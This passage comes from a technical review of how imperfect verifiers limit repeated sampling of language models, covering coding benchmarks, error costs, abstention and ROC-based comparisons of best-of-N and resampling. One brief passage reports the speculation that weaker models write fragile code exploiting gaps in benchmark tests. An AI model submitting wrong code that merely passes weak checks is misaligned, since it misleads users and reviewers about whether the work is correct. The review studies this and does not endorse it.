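- **MBPP:** The makers of MBPP+ had already cut the set to 378 tasks. Stroebl and colleagues dropped 29 more for the same reason as on HumanEval, and another 28 on which every solution that passed the original tests failed the extended ones, whichever model wrote it. The main cause of those failures was a fault in the testing software. This left 321.

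As a result, the check in the experiment has no false negatives. Dropping the 28 tasks also makes the test more conservative, because they would otherwise have counted as tasks with only false positives.

The models, all from 2024 or earlier, included GPT-4o, GPT-3.5, the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, Cohere's Command models, Phi-3, Mistral 7B, Vicuna 7B and the older CodeGen models. Each model produced at least 200 solutions per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task, at a temperature of 0.8. Command Light, one of the weakest, produced 1,000 per HumanEval task because so few of its solutions passed.

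With unlimited resampling, accuracy on each task reaches a ceiling equal to the share of passing solutions that are correct, and a few hundred samples are often enough to estimate it. Stroebl and colleagues plotted this ceiling against single-sample accuracy for each model. The points lay close to a rising straight line on both benchmarks and across model families, so the models that were weakest on a single attempt also had the lowest ceilings. Many of these weaker models stayed below GPT-4o's single-sample accuracy even with an infinite budget.

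Those figures leave out tasks on which a model produced no passing solution. Command Light produced none on a substantial fraction of HumanEval tasks, even after 1,000 attempts at each, so its position on the plot is uncertain. Counting the missing tasks as complete successes or complete failures gives wide bounds.

Poorly tested tasks cause much of the effect. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of the 321 MBPP tasks, fewer than 90% of the passing solutions were correct. On these tasks alone, the ceiling rose more steeply with a model's single-sample accuracy. On well-tested tasks, nearly every passing solution is correct, whichever model wrote it. The slope therefore depends on how many poorly tested tasks a benchmark contains, and better tests would flatten it.

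### Strong models make fewer errors, but harder ones

The value of f depends on both the check and the kinds of mistakes the generator makes. Iyengar re-analysed the solutions released by Stroebl and colleagues and calculated the share of wrong HumanEval solutions that passed the original tests. This share was 1.5% for Vicuna 7B and 31% for GPT-4o, and it rose with single-sample accuracy almost without exception across 17 models.

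Weaker models still have lower ceilings, even though GPT-4o's wrong solutions pass more often, because GPT-4o writes far fewer of them. For example, if Vicuna 7B were right 10% of the time and GPT-4o 85% of the time, Iyengar's rates would give a precision of 0.88 for Vicuna and 0.95 for GPT-4o. If the tests accepted 31% of Vicuna's errors, the same share as for GPT-4o, Vicuna's precision would be only 0.26. Weak models are closer to strong ones than they would be if f were the same for every model, because the tests catch a larger share of their errors.

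A language model acting as judge can narrow the gap further. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models judge one another's answers. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Wrong solutions from weaker models often contained contradictions or other visible slips, while those from stronger models followed consistently from an early mistake.

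Zhou and colleagues then compared accuracy among accepted answers, using GPT-4o as the judge. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, checking narrowed the gap between Gemma2-9B and Gemma2-27B from 10.3 points to 2.5. Over all the problems in each domain, it usually closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weak and a strong generator. Each generator's accuracy still has a ceiling, but when a judge rejects most of the weak model's wrong answers, that ceiling can be high enough to match the accuracy of a stronger model without checking. Whether a weak model can catch up therefore needs to be measured for each pair of models and each check.

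### What the wrongly accepted programs look like

CodeGen-6B wrote the HumanEval solution that turns positive decimals into whole numbers and passes because the original tests contain no decimals. The solution selects the right numbers from the list but applies Python's int function to each one, which drops everything after the decimal point. It returns 2.5 as 2 and 0.5 as 0, which isn't positive.

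Stroebl and colleagues read ten randomly chosen false positives and found three kinds of error. Some solutions had mistakes of logic, like this one. Others failed on unusual inputs, such as an empty list. A few were correct but too slow to finish in time on the larger inputs in the extended tests.

It isn't always clear whether a program is wrong. On one task, a program stopped with an error message when given an empty list, while the extended tests required it to return an empty list. The task description was ambiguous about which was correct. Stroebl and colleagues expect such ambiguity to affect weak and strong models about equally, but they didn't test this.

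They also speculate that weaker models understand the tasks less well and so write fragile code that exploits gaps in the tests. A difference in results between two sets of tests does not prove this. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, lists other possible causes for a difference between visible and hidden test results, including harder hidden cases, differences in scoring and random variation between runs. The remedy may depend on the cause, although the ceiling does not.

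False positives also had worse style. In a separate experiment on HumanEval, Stroebl and colleagues told the models to follow one of four rules: name variables in camelCase, name them in snake_case, keep lines and functions short, or comment every line. They drew 50 solutions per task for each rule. For every model and every rule, programs that passed only the original tests broke the rule more often than correct programs did. Task difficulty could explain part of the difference, since harder tasks may produce both more bugs and messier code. Even so, a user who accepts a false positive tends to get code that is harder to read, which makes the bug harder to find.

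### Larger software tasks

HumanEval functions are only a few lines long, and strong models already solve most of them. Iyengar extended the analysis to CodeContests by running 80,403 programs against their problems' public tests and then against the full test sets. The public tests again accepted more of the stronger generators' errors. They accepted no wrong programs on most problems, but many on a few. All three generators were older than GPT-4o, so the analysis covers a harder benchmark but no newer models.

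In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) provide evidence from larger tasks and more recent systems. They collected patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. This benchmark has 500 real issues from Python projects, and its tests come from the developers' fixes. GPT-5 wrote more tests for the code affected by each fix. It then wrote subtly wrong versions of the fix that passed the existing tests, and added tests to catch them.

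Of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, 2,184 (20%) failed the new, stronger tests. The table shows the five highest-ranked agents. Its last column, calculated from the two scores, gives the share of patches passing the original tests that also passed the stronger ones.

| Agent | Score with original tests | Score with stronger tests | Share still passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRAE with Doubao-Seed-Code | 78.8% | 62.2% | 79% |
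| live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 77.4% | 65.4% | 84% |
| Atlassian Rovo Dev | 76.8% | 61.2% | 80% |
| EPAM AI/Run with Claude 4 Sonnet | 76.8% | 63.8% | 83% |
| ACoder | 76.4% | 61.8% | 81% |

One issue in Django, a web framework, closely resembles the HumanEval example. The correct fix converts a database password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 patches without the conversion passed. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, 47 had logic errors and 35 were incomplete fixes.

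Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues found that the new tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details specific to the developers' own fix, and they corrected those tests by hand. With those 53 issues excluded, the new tests still reject 1,683 patches, or 15%.

Each agent submitted only one patch per issue, so the study doesn't test the effect of repeated sampling. With more attempts, additional patches would come mostly from the issues an agent finds hardest, where the share of correct ones is probably lower. The five agents are also too close in ability to show whether weaker agents have lower ceilings. The study does show that the false positives found in short exercises also occur in realistic software work, and that harder tasks don't necessarily have better tests. On 150 issues from the more difficult SWE-bench Pro, the same method lowered scores by an average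 of 16.5 points, compared with 14.6 on SWE-bench Verified.

### Could more computation improve the check?

Stroebl and colleagues gave the generator unlimited compute but kept the tests fixed. A user could instead use some of the compute for checking. If two checks each accept 10% of wrong answers and their errors are independent, only 1% of wrong answers pass both. The accuracy ceiling then rises from 71% to 96% for a generator that is right 20% of the time, and from 17% to 67% for one that is right 2% of the time.

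Two papers give evidence that this can work. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale* (Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi, 2025), a model sampled answers at random and checked them itself. Scaling up both steps gave sustained improvements and raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's reasoning performance above that of o1-Preview, an early OpenAI reasoning model. In *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026), a code check at first accepted 55 of 100 wrong programs. It accepted 26 once it stopped counting printed output as an answer, and none after hidden tests were added.

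If a check accepts none of a hundred wrong answers, its true false-positive rate could still be up to about 3%, which would limit the 0.02 generator to an accuracy of about 0.40. The result also applies only to the errors in the test set. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) explains that a check needs testing on the generator's own mistakes because it can be excellent on random errors and still miss the ones that this generator tends to make.

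The same blind spots limit the benefit of repeated checking. Suppose 5% of a generator's wrong answers pass every available check. However many checks the user adds, f can't fall below 0.05, and the ceilings can't rise above 0.83 and 0.29. Iyengar compared one call to a randomly chosen language-model judge with a majority vote of nine such calls. On the science questions of GPQA, the average ceiling rose from 0.57 to 0.64. On MATH-500, it stayed at 0.72, because many of the wrong answers got past most of the judges. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of imperfect checks in training, nine leading judges are equivalent to only about two independent votes.

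Someone also has to write the stronger check. Yu and colleagues could work from the developers' correct fix, but a user facing a new issue doesn't have one. Stroebl and colleagues note that even human-written tests are rarely available in practice, so a model would often have to write them. They left this for future work but expect it could widen the gap between weak and strong models. For instance, if each model writes its own tests, the weaker one may write worse ones. Faulty tests would also reject correct programs.

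The ceiling applies to a loop that returns the first accepted answer, or one chosen at random. A user could instead collect many accepted answers and take a vote, as Filter-Vote does. For the 0.02 generator, 17% of accepted answers are correct, which is enough to win the vote if the accepted mistakes all differ from one another. But a gap in the tests can let the same common mistake through every time, and that mistake may then win.

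Stroebl and colleagues did not try to make the samples more varied either. Varying the prompt can raise p on problems that the model otherwise rarely solves, which would raise the ceiling on those problems. But it may also produce new kinds of wrong answers that the check misses, so precision could rise or fall even if coverage increases.

### Limits of the study, and filtered training data

Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge several limits besides the restriction to code. Different prompts might have changed the number of false positives. The study did not investigate whether the models had seen the benchmarks in training and learned solutions suited to the standard tests. It also did not test revising solutions that had passed. The ceiling holds in any domain, provided the check and the generator stay the same and the loop returns the first accepted answer. The number of attempts worth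 making also depends on how much harm an accepted error does, which varies by application.

False positives also affect training. Developers often build training data for reasoning models by sampling many solutions and keeping those that pass a check, so wrong solutions that pass enter the data as examples of correct work. Stroebl and colleagues hypothesize that weak models combined with imperfect checks will not produce data good enough to train competitive reasoning models, but they did not test this.

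Sampling more attempts per problem can make the collected solutions less accurate. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) explains that extra attempts make very hard problems more likely to yield a passing solution, and solutions to those problems are the least reliable. Suppose a developer keeps one passing solution per problem, using a check that accepts 10% of wrong answers. The model is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 2% of the time on the rest. With one attempt per problem, about 10% of the solutions kept are wrong. With 20 attempts per problem, the developer keeps nearly twice as many solutions, but about 40% of them are wrong.

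## How many attempts are worth making when accepted errors are costly?

The loss of accuracy from extra attempts affects users as well as training data. If wrong answers are harmful, for example because they put a bug into working software, another attempt may eventually do more harm than good, even when computation is free.

### Why later answers are less reliable

Accuracy declines with more attempts because the problems differ in difficulty. The loop usually accepts an answer to an easy problem within a few attempts, so the problems still open after that are mostly hard ones. The generator writes fewer correct answers to these, so wrong answers make up more of the accepted answers. Accuracy doesn't decline on any single problem, because the samples are independent.

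*Mining or Synthesis?* grouped mathematics problems by how many attempts it took to obtain both a passing and a failing solution, and had human experts check the passing solutions. The experts judged 28% of them wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35% for those that took three or four, and 49% for those that took five to eight. Two language models acting as judges found far fewer errors, but the share they judged wrong also roughly doubled from the first group to the last.

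Differences between checks can make later accepted answers more reliable. Suppose a generator is right 20% of the time on every problem. Half the problems have perfect checks, and the other half have checks that accept 20% of wrong answers. The loosely checked problems tend to get an accepted answer sooner, so fewer of them remain in later attempts. The share of accepted answers that are correct therefore rises from 71% on the first attempt to 91% on the tenth. Later accepted answers are less reliable only if differences in difficulty between problems outweigh this effect.

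### A calculation with easy and hard tasks

Stroebl and colleagues work out the effect for a simple case in which every task is either easy or hard and the loop can't tell which. They take the values from Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, counting a task as easy if a single sample solves it at least half the time:

- 58% of tasks are easy, and a sample is correct on them with probability 0.87.
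- 42% are hard, and a sample is correct on them with probability 0.13.
- The tests accept every correct answer and reject 75% of wrong ones.

The first attempt produces an accepted correct answer with probability 0.58 × 0.87 + 0.42 × 0.13 = 0.559. It produces an accepted wrong answer with probability 0.25 × (0.58 × 0.13 + 0.42 × 0.87) = 0.110.

A rejection is evidence that the task is hard. The tests reject an attempt with probability 0.75 × 0.13 = 0.0975 on an easy task and 0.75 × 0.87 = 0.6525 on a hard one. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the task is easy after one rejection is

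0.58 × 0.0975 / (0.58 × 0.0975 + 0.42 × 0.6525) = 0.17

Each further rejection again multiplies the first term by 0.0975 and the second by 0.6525. The table below shows the chances of acceptance as shares of all runs, including those that ended earlier.

| Attempt | Chance that the task is easy | Correct answer accepted | Wrong answer accepted | Correct answers per wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
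| 1 | 58% | 0.559 | 0.110 | 5.1 |
| 2 | 17% | 0.085 | 0.061 | 1.4 |
| 3 | 3% | 0.028 | 0.039 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.5% | 0.016 | 0.025 | 0.62 |

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an accepted error loses C points, and no answer scores 0. An attempt is worth making if C is smaller than the number in the last column. The best limit is therefore three attempts if C is 0.7, two if C is 1, and one if C is 2. If C is more than about 5, it is best not to try at all. If C is less than about 0.6, every further attempt is worth making, because even the hard tasks alone give 0.6 correct answers per wrong one.

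(The paper's formula for the value of an attempt seems to use the updated beliefs in one place where the original 58% and 42% belong. This changes the size of the rewards but not the best limit. The figures here use the original shares.)

The average reward per task shows how much the choice of limit matters.

| Limit on attempts | Errors cost nothing | Errors cost 0.7 | Errors cost 1 | Errors cost 2 |
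|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.559 | 0.482 | 0.449 | 0.339 |
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.524 | 0.472 | 0.301 |
| 3 | 0.672 | 0.525 | 0.461 | 0.251 |
| None | 0.716 | 0.518 | 0.432 | 0.149 |

When the penalty for an accepted error is 0.7, a user who sets no limit on attempts earns almost as much reward as one who uses the best limit, but when the penalty is 2, having no limit loses more than half the reward.

A limit on attempts is a crude substitute for knowing how hard the task is. On easy tasks, 96% of accepted answers are correct, compared with 37% on hard ones. With a penalty of 2 for each accepted error, a user who could tell easy tasks from hard ones would sample on the easy ones until an answer passed and skip the hard ones. This would give an average reward of 0.517, compared with 0.339 for the best fixed limit.

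Past results can supply some of this knowledge. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) studied how to divide a budget of attempts among many problems when a check confirms each success. On the hardest set, using a related model's success rates on the same problems to choose which to try next raised the share solved from 14% to 27%. The gain almost disappeared when the check accepted 5% of wrong answers, because most of the hopeless problems were then removed from the pool after a wrong answer was accepted.

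The computation each sample uses is a separate reason to stop, even if accepted errors do no harm. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (2025) models each new sample as a box that takes computation to open and contains an unknown reward. Its stopping rule matched the average reward of best-of-N with 15% to 35% fewer samples. Stroebl and colleagues' calculation treats samples as free, so its limit comes entirely from the harm done by accepted errors.

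### The experiment on HumanEval

Stroebl and colleagues also measured the best limit on real samples. They generated 200 solutions per HumanEval task with each model and simulated the loop as follows:

1. Put the 200 solutions in random order.
2. Go through the first K until one passes the original tests.
3. Give 1 point if that solution is correct by the extended tests, and subtract 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it is not. Give 0 if none of the K solutions passes.
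4. Repeat with 1,000 random orders and average the points, for every K up to 200.

With a 4-point penalty for each error, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models plotted. With a high enough penalty, the best limit was zero. GPT-4o's curves were nearly flat, so it gained little from repeated attempts. When the researchers applied their calculation to other models, a penalty of 10 made zero the best limit for almost all of them.

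Most tasks were either very easy or very hard for a given model, which is why a calculation with only two levels of difficulty matches the experiment reasonably well. Averaging over 1,000 random orders evens out the effect of which solution comes first. Every order uses the same solutions and tasks, though, so the averaging doesn't measure how much the best limit on attempts would change on another benchmark.

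The best limit on attempts varied by model. For Llama 3.1 70B, the share of false positives rose steeply with the number of attempts. It rose much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command families, and their best limit was much higher, especially when the penalty for errors was small. Stroebl and colleagues found no intuitive reason for this difference.

One possible reason is that the tests reject more of the weaker models' wrong answers, as Iyengar found when re-analysing the same data. The calculation above assumes that the tests accept 25% of wrong answers. If they accepted only 5%, even the hard tasks would give about three correct answers per wrong one, and there would be no reason to stop making attempts if the error cost were below 3. Code Llama is weaker than Llama 3.1 70B, so this explanation would fit, but it is a guess until someone compares the models task by task.

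### What does an error cost?

The best limit on attempts depends heavily on C, and Stroebl and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence of C's value in any real deployment. They expect C to be far above 1 in security-critical software, where a bug can become a vulnerability, and lower where less is at stake.

Any value of C implies a minimum level of confidence. An answer that is correct with probability q earns q − C(1 − q) on average, which is positive when

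q > C / (1 + C)

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) instead derives the penalty for an error from a chosen confidence level. Subtracting t/(1 − t) points for each error makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t. The penalty is 1 point for 50% confidence, 3 for 75% (the paper prints 2, apparently by mistake) and 9 for 90%. Some national exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties to discourage guessing.

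Researchers have chosen very different penalties for a wrong answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026), a test of systems that answer questions from stored documents, sets the penalty at 4, so answering is worthwhile only at 80% confidence or more. Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025), in *Is That Your Final Answer?*, use 0, 1 and 20. None of these values measures harm. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* describes setting penalties by real harm as impractical, because harm differs between problems, applications and users. It recommends stating the required confidence in each question.

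When a person reviews every answer, an error may mainly waste the reviewer's time. *Abstain and Validate* (Cambronero, Tufano and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that repairs bugs in Google's code. On 174 bugs reported by people, a single attempt succeeded 11% of the time. The researchers added two filters. One language model read each bug report and skipped bugs the agent was unlikely to fix. Another judged the finished patches against a description of a correct fix, which it had written from the bug report and the original code.

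The strictest setting raised the success rate to 53%, but only 12 bugs still had a patch to show. The table converts the reported rates into numbers of patches, assuming that a developer sees one patch per bug. The last column gives the range of harm from an incorrect patch, as a fraction of the value of a correct one, for which each setting is the best of those listed.

| Filtering | Bugs left | Correct patches | Wrong patches | Best if a wrong patch costs |
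|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 174 | 20 | 154 | Under 0.08 |
| Skip unlikely bugs, keep patches judged correct | 33 | 10 | 23 | 0.08 to 0.11 |
| Skip unlikely bugs, keep the top quarter of patches | 25 | 9 | 16 | 0.11 to 0.23 |
| Skip unlikely bugs, keep the top tenth of patches | 12 | 6 | 6 | 0.23 to 1.1 |
| Show no patches | 0 | 0 | 0 | Over 1.1 |

If reading a wrong patch wastes 15 minutes and a correct patch saves two hours, the ratio of time lost to time saved is 0.125, and the third setting is best. The boundaries between settings are rough because the results for the strictest one rest on only 12 bugs. They also hold only if the reviewer notices every wrong patch, since one that gets through could do far more harm than wasting the time spent reading it.

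### What declining to answer is worth

So far, giving no answer has earned 0 points. Jurayj and colleagues point out that refusing can carry a cost of its own, though they leave it out of their experiments. It can also have value, for example if a stronger model or a person takes over the task. If declining is worth B points, a correct answer gains only 1 − B and an error loses C + B. Another attempt then pays if

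correct answers per wrong one > (C + B) / (1 − B)

In the easy-and-hard example with C = 1, the best limit is two attempts if declining is worth nothing (B = 0). If someone else can take over and B is 0.5, the ratio must exceed 3 and the best limit falls to one. If leaving a task unanswered does harm, B is negative and the user should try longer. With C = 2, lowering B from 0 to −0.5 means the ratio only has to exceed 1, and the best limit rises from one attempt to two.

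Some systems return an answer even when every candidate has been rejected. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) analyses a loop that makes at most M attempts and keeps the last candidate if the check has rejected them all. If each attempt passes with probability s, the loop makes (1 − (1 − s)^M)/s attempts on average. Keeping a rejected candidate doesn't change this number, so it saves no computation. In the example with C = 1 and a limit of two, 18% of runs end without an accepted answer. The tests in that example accept every correct answer, so all the rejected ones are wrong, and returning them would cut the average reward from 0.47 to 0.29.

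Declining to answer is less attractive when the check also rejects correct answers and errors carry no penalty. Iyengar examined a language model that judged patches for SWE-bench Verified. With one attempt per issue, rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them. Iyengar's planning method, which picks settings from a small labelled trial, used no check with one attempt, a lenient one with two, and a stricter one with four or more. With two or more attempts, choosing the patch with the highest score resolved more issues than applying any of the cut-offs tested. If wrong patches were penalised, a check could be worth using even with a single attempt.

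A system can also withhold an answer when the model's own confidence in it is low. Jurayj and colleagues tested this on 30 competition problems with two reasoning models, letting them reason for longer instead of drawing more samples. When each wrong answer lost 1 point, withholding answers below a confidence of 0.95 greatly improved both models' scores. Longer reasoning raised the models' confidence in correct answers, but at high thresholds it sometimes lowered the accuracy of the answers they gave, because they answered more questions. Extra attempts have a similar effect in resampling.

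Developers can train a model to decline to answer by rewarding correct answers and penalising errors, but a fixed penalty gives the model a single tolerance for risk. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a method for training a model to follow any confidence target stated in the prompt.

In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to release, leaving the model itself unchanged. They scored it with error penalties of 1.9 and 5.7 times the reward for a correct answer. On TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, the system with the selector answered 30.9% of questions with a 14.5% error rate. When it used the original model's own confidence instead, adjusted on 500 separate questions with known answers, it answered 20.2% with a 23.0%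 error rate. On NQ-Open, a second set, the selector again did better than the model's own confidence, but its average score was below zero, so refusing every question would have scored higher.

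## Is a reward-model ranker different from a verifier?

The working distinction so far, from Stroebl and colleagues, is that a ranker compares candidates while a verifier judges each one alone. This mostly describes how a program uses the scores rather than the model that produces them. In Iyengar's tests on SWE-bench Verified, for example, a language-model judge scored each patch, and the same scores could be used to reject patches below a cut-off, making the judge a verifier, or to pick the best of several, making it a ranker.

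### Turning one into the other

Most reward models also score one answer at a time, and a program then compares the scores and picks the highest. A user can turn such a model into a verifier by setting a threshold and accepting every answer that scores at or above it. Bae did this with stored reward-model scores, choosing a threshold that let through a fixed share of the wrong answers in a calibration set. Bae then measured how many right and wrong answers passed on other problems.

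A verifier can just as easily serve as a ranker, because accepting or rejecting an answer amounts to scoring it 1 or 0. Several answers often tie for the top score. If best-of-N breaks ties at random, it returns a random accepted answer, which is correct exactly as often as the first accepted answer would be. If no answer passes, it returns a random rejected one.

In the earlier example, where 20% of samples are correct and the check accepts all of those and 10% of wrong ones, 28% of samples pass and the precision is 0.71. Best-of-N is therefore right with probability

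0.71 × (1 − 0.72^N)

This is also the accuracy of a resampling loop with a limit of N attempts. With N = 10, the loop draws 3.4 samples on average and returns nothing in 4% of runs. Best-of-N always draws ten samples and returns a wrong answer in those 4% of runs.

If the check also rejects correct answers, best-of-N does slightly better than the loop because it never abstains. When the check rejects every sample, best-of-N returns one at random, which is occasionally correct. For example, if the check rejects half of the correct answers, then with ten samples the loop is right 48% of the time and best-of-N is right 50% of the time.

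### What a threshold needs from a score

Ranking uses only the order of the scores for answers to the same problem. Using a reward model as a verifier, with one score threshold for all problems, works well only if a given score means about the same on each problem. Training on human preferences does not ensure this, because it constrains only the differences between scores for the same prompt. All the answers to one prompt could therefore score above the threshold, regardless of their quality.

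In Iyengar's SWE-bench data, part of the judge's apparent skill came from telling easy issues from hard ones. A correct patch outscored a wrong one 79% of the time when the two could come from different issues, but only 75% of the time when both addressed the same issue. An issue's average score also correlated with how often the agent solved it (a correlation of 0.59). Recognizing hard issues can help a verifier decide when to return nothing, but it doesn't help a ranker choose among patches for one issue.

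For the same reason, a good ranker can give inaccurate probabilities. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* therefore reports both best-of-N accuracy and how well predicted probabilities match actual correctness.

Some rankers do not score answers individually, such as majority voting or a language model that reads several candidates together and picks the best. The working distinction between rankers and verifiers holds firmly for these methods, because an answer's rank depends on the other candidates.

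### Differences of use

If a model scores each answer alone, using it as a ranker differs from using it as a verifier only in whether the method can return no answer, has a fixed budget, and runs in parallel. A designer can remove the first difference by discarding the best-of-N winner if its score is too low.

The budget is harder to equalise because users of resampling control the number of samples only indirectly, through the threshold. In *ROC-n-reroll*, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) list this indirect control and the difficulty of running the loop in parallel as the two practical disadvantages of resampling.

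A compromise is to draw small batches in parallel and stop after the first batch that contains an accepted answer. In the 0.2 example, batches of four take 1.4 rounds and 5.5 samples on average, while one-at-a-time resampling takes 3.6 rounds and 3.6 samples. Both methods reach an accuracy of 0.71, but batching uses about two more samples and makes the wait much shorter.

### The ROC curve

To compare the two methods, Dorner and colleagues consider every threshold that a score allows. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots *t*, the share of correct answers that pass, against *f*, the share of wrong answers that pass, as the threshold changes. It runs from the bottom left, where almost nothing passes, to the top right, where everything does.

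The curve for the yes-or-no check in the example consists of two straight lines, one rising steeply from (0, 0) to (0.1, 1) and the other running flat from there to (1, 1). Points along the lines correspond to partly random rules. For instance, if a program accepts every answer that passes and a randomly chosen 31% or so of those that fail, *f* is 0.375 and *t* is still 1.

Dorner and colleagues prove that, on a given problem, the accuracy of both methods depends only on the single-sample accuracy *p* and this curve. Nothing else about the reward model matters. For resampling without a limit, the average number of samples is

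C = 1 / (p·t + (1 − p)·f)

and the accuracy is again the precision of the check, which in terms of C is

accuracy = C·p·t

With *t* = 1 and *f* = 0.1, C is 3.6 and the accuracy is 71%. The looser rule that accepts 31% of failing answers takes 2 samples on average and has an accuracy of 40%.

The formula for best-of-N uses the whole curve. Let ψ(f) be the probability that a random sample falls below the threshold at which a share *f* of wrong answers pass:

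ψ(f) = p·(1 − t(f)) + (1 − p)·(1 − f)

Then

accuracy = 1 − (1 − p) × N × ∫₀¹ ψ(f)^(N−1) df

The part after the minus sign is the chance that a wrong answer wins. Any one of the N samples is wrong with probability 1 − p. If it is wrong, the share *f* of wrong answers that score above it is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. It wins if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability ψ(f)^(N−1). Averaging over *f* and multiplying by N, because any sample could be the winner, gives the formula. With a perfect score, the formula reduces to the coverage formula, 1 − (1 − p)^N. With the yes-or-no check, it gives 0.71 × (1 − 0.72^N), as before.

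(The integral assumes that ties have probability zero, which is false for a yes-or-no check. Dorner and colleagues deal with this by adding a tiny random amount to each score. This breaks ties at random, leaves the accuracy of best-of-N unchanged, and joins the points of the ROC curve with straight lines.)

### The same ceiling at different speeds

The table compares the two methods on the 0.2 problem when both may draw the same number of samples on average.

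| Average samples allowed | Resampling | Best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Resampling reaches its ceiling at 3.6 samples and has no use for more. Best-of-N approaches the same ceiling gradually. The ceiling depends on the slope *r* of the ROC curve where it leaves the origin, which is the ratio of *t* to *f* under the strictest thresholds:

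limit = r·p / (r·p + 1 − p)

The check has a slope of 10, which gives an accuracy of 2/2.8, or 0.71. If some correct answers score higher than every wrong answer, the curve starts above the origin instead, and both methods can reach an accuracy of 1.

Dorner and colleagues also prove that resampling is at least as accurate as best-of-N at the same average number of samples, provided the ROC curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. In best-of-N, a sample is chosen if it scores higher than the best of the other N − 1, so the threshold it must beat rises and falls with their scores. On average, a share (N − 1)/N of the generator's answers fall below this threshold. A resampling loop that averages N samples rejects the same share, but its threshold is fixed. When the curve is concave, the extra wrong answers accepted at low thresholds outnumber those rejected at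 high ones, so a varying threshold lowers accuracy.

Best-of-N and resampling differ from the first extra sample. Going from one candidate to two can improve best-of-N by at most *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.16 here, even with perfect scoring. Resampling can improve by up to *p*, or 0.2, with an average of one extra sample.

This comparison uses only the average number of samples. It doesn't account for resampling's occasional long runs or the time it takes to draw samples one at a time, so an operator who has to answer within a fixed time may still prefer best-of-N.

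The ceiling may also apply to training. Reinforcement learning often rewards a model for answers that pass a check and penalises it for moving too far from its original behaviour. Dorner and colleagues show that, as the penalty shrinks to zero, the best possible policy produces answers in the same proportions as resampling with that check. A perfectly trained model would then make the same mistakes as resampling, but would need only one sample per answer.

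### Why early gains do not predict late ones

With few samples, accuracy depends mostly on the upper right of the ROC curve, where the threshold removes only obviously bad answers. With many samples, it depends on the lower left, where only top-scoring answers pass. The same score can perform well in one region and poorly in the other.

Suppose the check in the example also gives some accepted answers a "high pass". In one version, half of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones get it. In another, none of the correct answers and 2% of the wrong ones get it. Both versions still accept every correct answer and 10% of the wrong ones.

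| Candidates | Plain yes or no | Helpful high pass | Misleading high pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.34 |
| 4 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.62 |
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.15 |
| Unlimited | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0 |

With two candidates, the three perform almost equally well. Best-of-2 accuracy depends only on *p* and the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. The area is 0.95 for the plain check, 0.965 for the helpful version and 0.94 for the misleading one.

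Dorner and colleagues prove that this can happen at any budget. However many candidates an experimenter has tried, some scores match the existing results as closely as desired but lead to a final accuracy of 0, while others lead to 1. Knowing that the curve is concave rules out a decline, but final accuracy could still be anywhere from the current level up to 1. Their result for resampling is similar.

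A user therefore needs labelled answers from the very top of the score range to predict accuracy at a large budget, and such answers are rare. In the example, only two of every 100 wrong answers would get a high pass on average.

### When more candidates make best-of-N worse

The misleading version performs best with ten candidates and gets worse with more. Its ROC curve is flat at first, because only wrong answers pass the strictest threshold, and then rises steeply, so it is not concave. Dorner and colleagues show that if answers are either right or wrong, best-of-N can get worse with more candidates only when the ROC curve is not concave.

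This is because the slope of the curve at a given score is the ratio of how often correct answers get that score to how often wrong answers do. If the curve is concave, a higher score is always at least as strong evidence of correctness as a lower one, so choosing the highest-scoring answer can't reduce accuracy. Over-optimisation requires a range of scores in which a higher score means an answer is less likely to be correct. The reward model described earlier, which overrated 1% of samples, is an example, because its highest-scoring answers were all wrong.

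The effect of a non-concave ROC curve also depends on where the curve fails to be concave. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) models the scores of correct and wrong answers as bell curves. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, best-of-N accuracy first improves and then collapses as N grows. If the scores of correct answers vary more, accuracy approaches 1. The ROC curve is not concave in that case either, but the non-concave part is among the lowest scores.

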